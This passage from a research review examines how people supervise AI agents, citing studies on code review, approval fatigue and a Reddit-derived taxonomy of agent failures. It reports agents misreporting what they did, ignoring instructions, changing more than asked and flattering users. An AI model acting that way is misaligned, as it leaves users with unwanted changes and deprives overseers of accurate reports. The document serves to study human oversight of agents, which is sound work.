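- It is reasonable to trust the agent in an unfamiliar area.

Experiments suggest where these rules can fail. In the study by He and colleagues, participants trusted flawed plans as often as correct ones. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programs could pass their tests and still contain a defect. The last rule leads people to trust the agent most on subjects they know least about. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said they had reviewed every line and the lines "looked legit".

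Reviewing was hard work because the developers hadn't written the code themselves. One said, "my understanding of it is very surface level", and spent a long time working out how to change something as small as a font size. Some also had to review the whole program again after each correction, in case the agent had changed something else. A traveller who asks an agent to replace one hotel faces the same problem, since the agent may also have changed the tram times and restaurants in the itinerary.

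The developers applied different rules to different work. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. This seems more selective than the checking Yazan and colleagues recorded, but the developers were choosing by how serious a mistake would be, which they knew in advance, without knowing whether the agent had made one. They were also describing their own habits, and records of their work might show less selective checking.

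### The failures people remember

Interviews depend on memory, and people forget many of the failures they have seen. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind being studied, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 types. Participants then read examples, and at least one person reported having experienced each type. Of the 16 people asked about agents that flatter or apologise too much, 13 had encountered one, but nobody had mentioned this behaviour unprompted.

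The researchers had identified the 23 types of failure from 163,487 Reddit posts, mostly in communities about coding. The most common complaints were that agents kept running without making progress (15% of reported failures), ignored an explicit instruction (13%), departed from the expected course (12%) and misreported what they had done (10%). How often posts mentioned a type of failure was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it. Collections of complaints are therefore useful for identifying types of failure, but not for estimating how common they are.

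People who had experienced a type of failure rated it about 0.6 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than people who only thought it plausible. They were also 0.9 points more willing to delegate again and found the failure easier to notice. They may have learned how to deal with it or just become used to it. The study also recruited only people who still used agents often, so it may have missed those who stopped after the worst failures.

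One participant's agent changed more than they had asked for, so they discarded the changes and did the job themselves. They still rated the failure as only slightly serious and said they would probably delegate again, but they had also started checking the agent's changes directly instead of trusting its summary.

Participants also tended to suggest restricting an agent's permissions when it had exceeded its authority, and checking its work by hand when it had misreported that work. People who had experienced a failure were more likely to propose clearer instructions or more checking, while those who had only imagined it were more likely to propose new permissions.

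### Reliance after months of use

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using AI for a long time weakens the skills people need to supervise it. They build on Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that operators of an automated system lose practice and are then least prepared when it fails. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who are repeatedly asked for approval stop paying attention to what they approve.

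Approval fatigue and skill loss need different evidence. Anthropic's tester results fit approval fatigue, which might disappear after a break or with fewer requests. Skill loss takes longer, and showing it would require testing the same people without AI, before and after months of using it. None of the field studies above did this.

It is also uncertain whether experience makes people better at noticing mistakes. Neither He and colleagues nor Dissanayake and colleagues found that it helped. Experienced users do seem to change where they look, however. The developers spent less time on prototypes than on important code, and Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than single actions.

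Whether this selective checking works depends on where the errors are. Suppose an agent makes 10 errors in 100 actions, and 20 of the actions look risky. Someone who checks all 100 gets tired and catches half of the errors, which is 5. Someone who checks only the risky 20 stays alert and catches 80% of the errors there. The number they catch is:

If 6 of the 10 errors are in risky-looking actions: 0.8 × 6 = 4.8

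If only 2 of them are: 0.8 × 2 = 1.6

In the first case, selective checking catches almost as many errors with a fifth of the checks, but in the second it misses most of them. The second case is a concern because participants in Mittal and colleagues' study expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. For example, an experienced traveller may examine every payment an agent wants to make but never ask why it chose a hotel at the top of a steep street.
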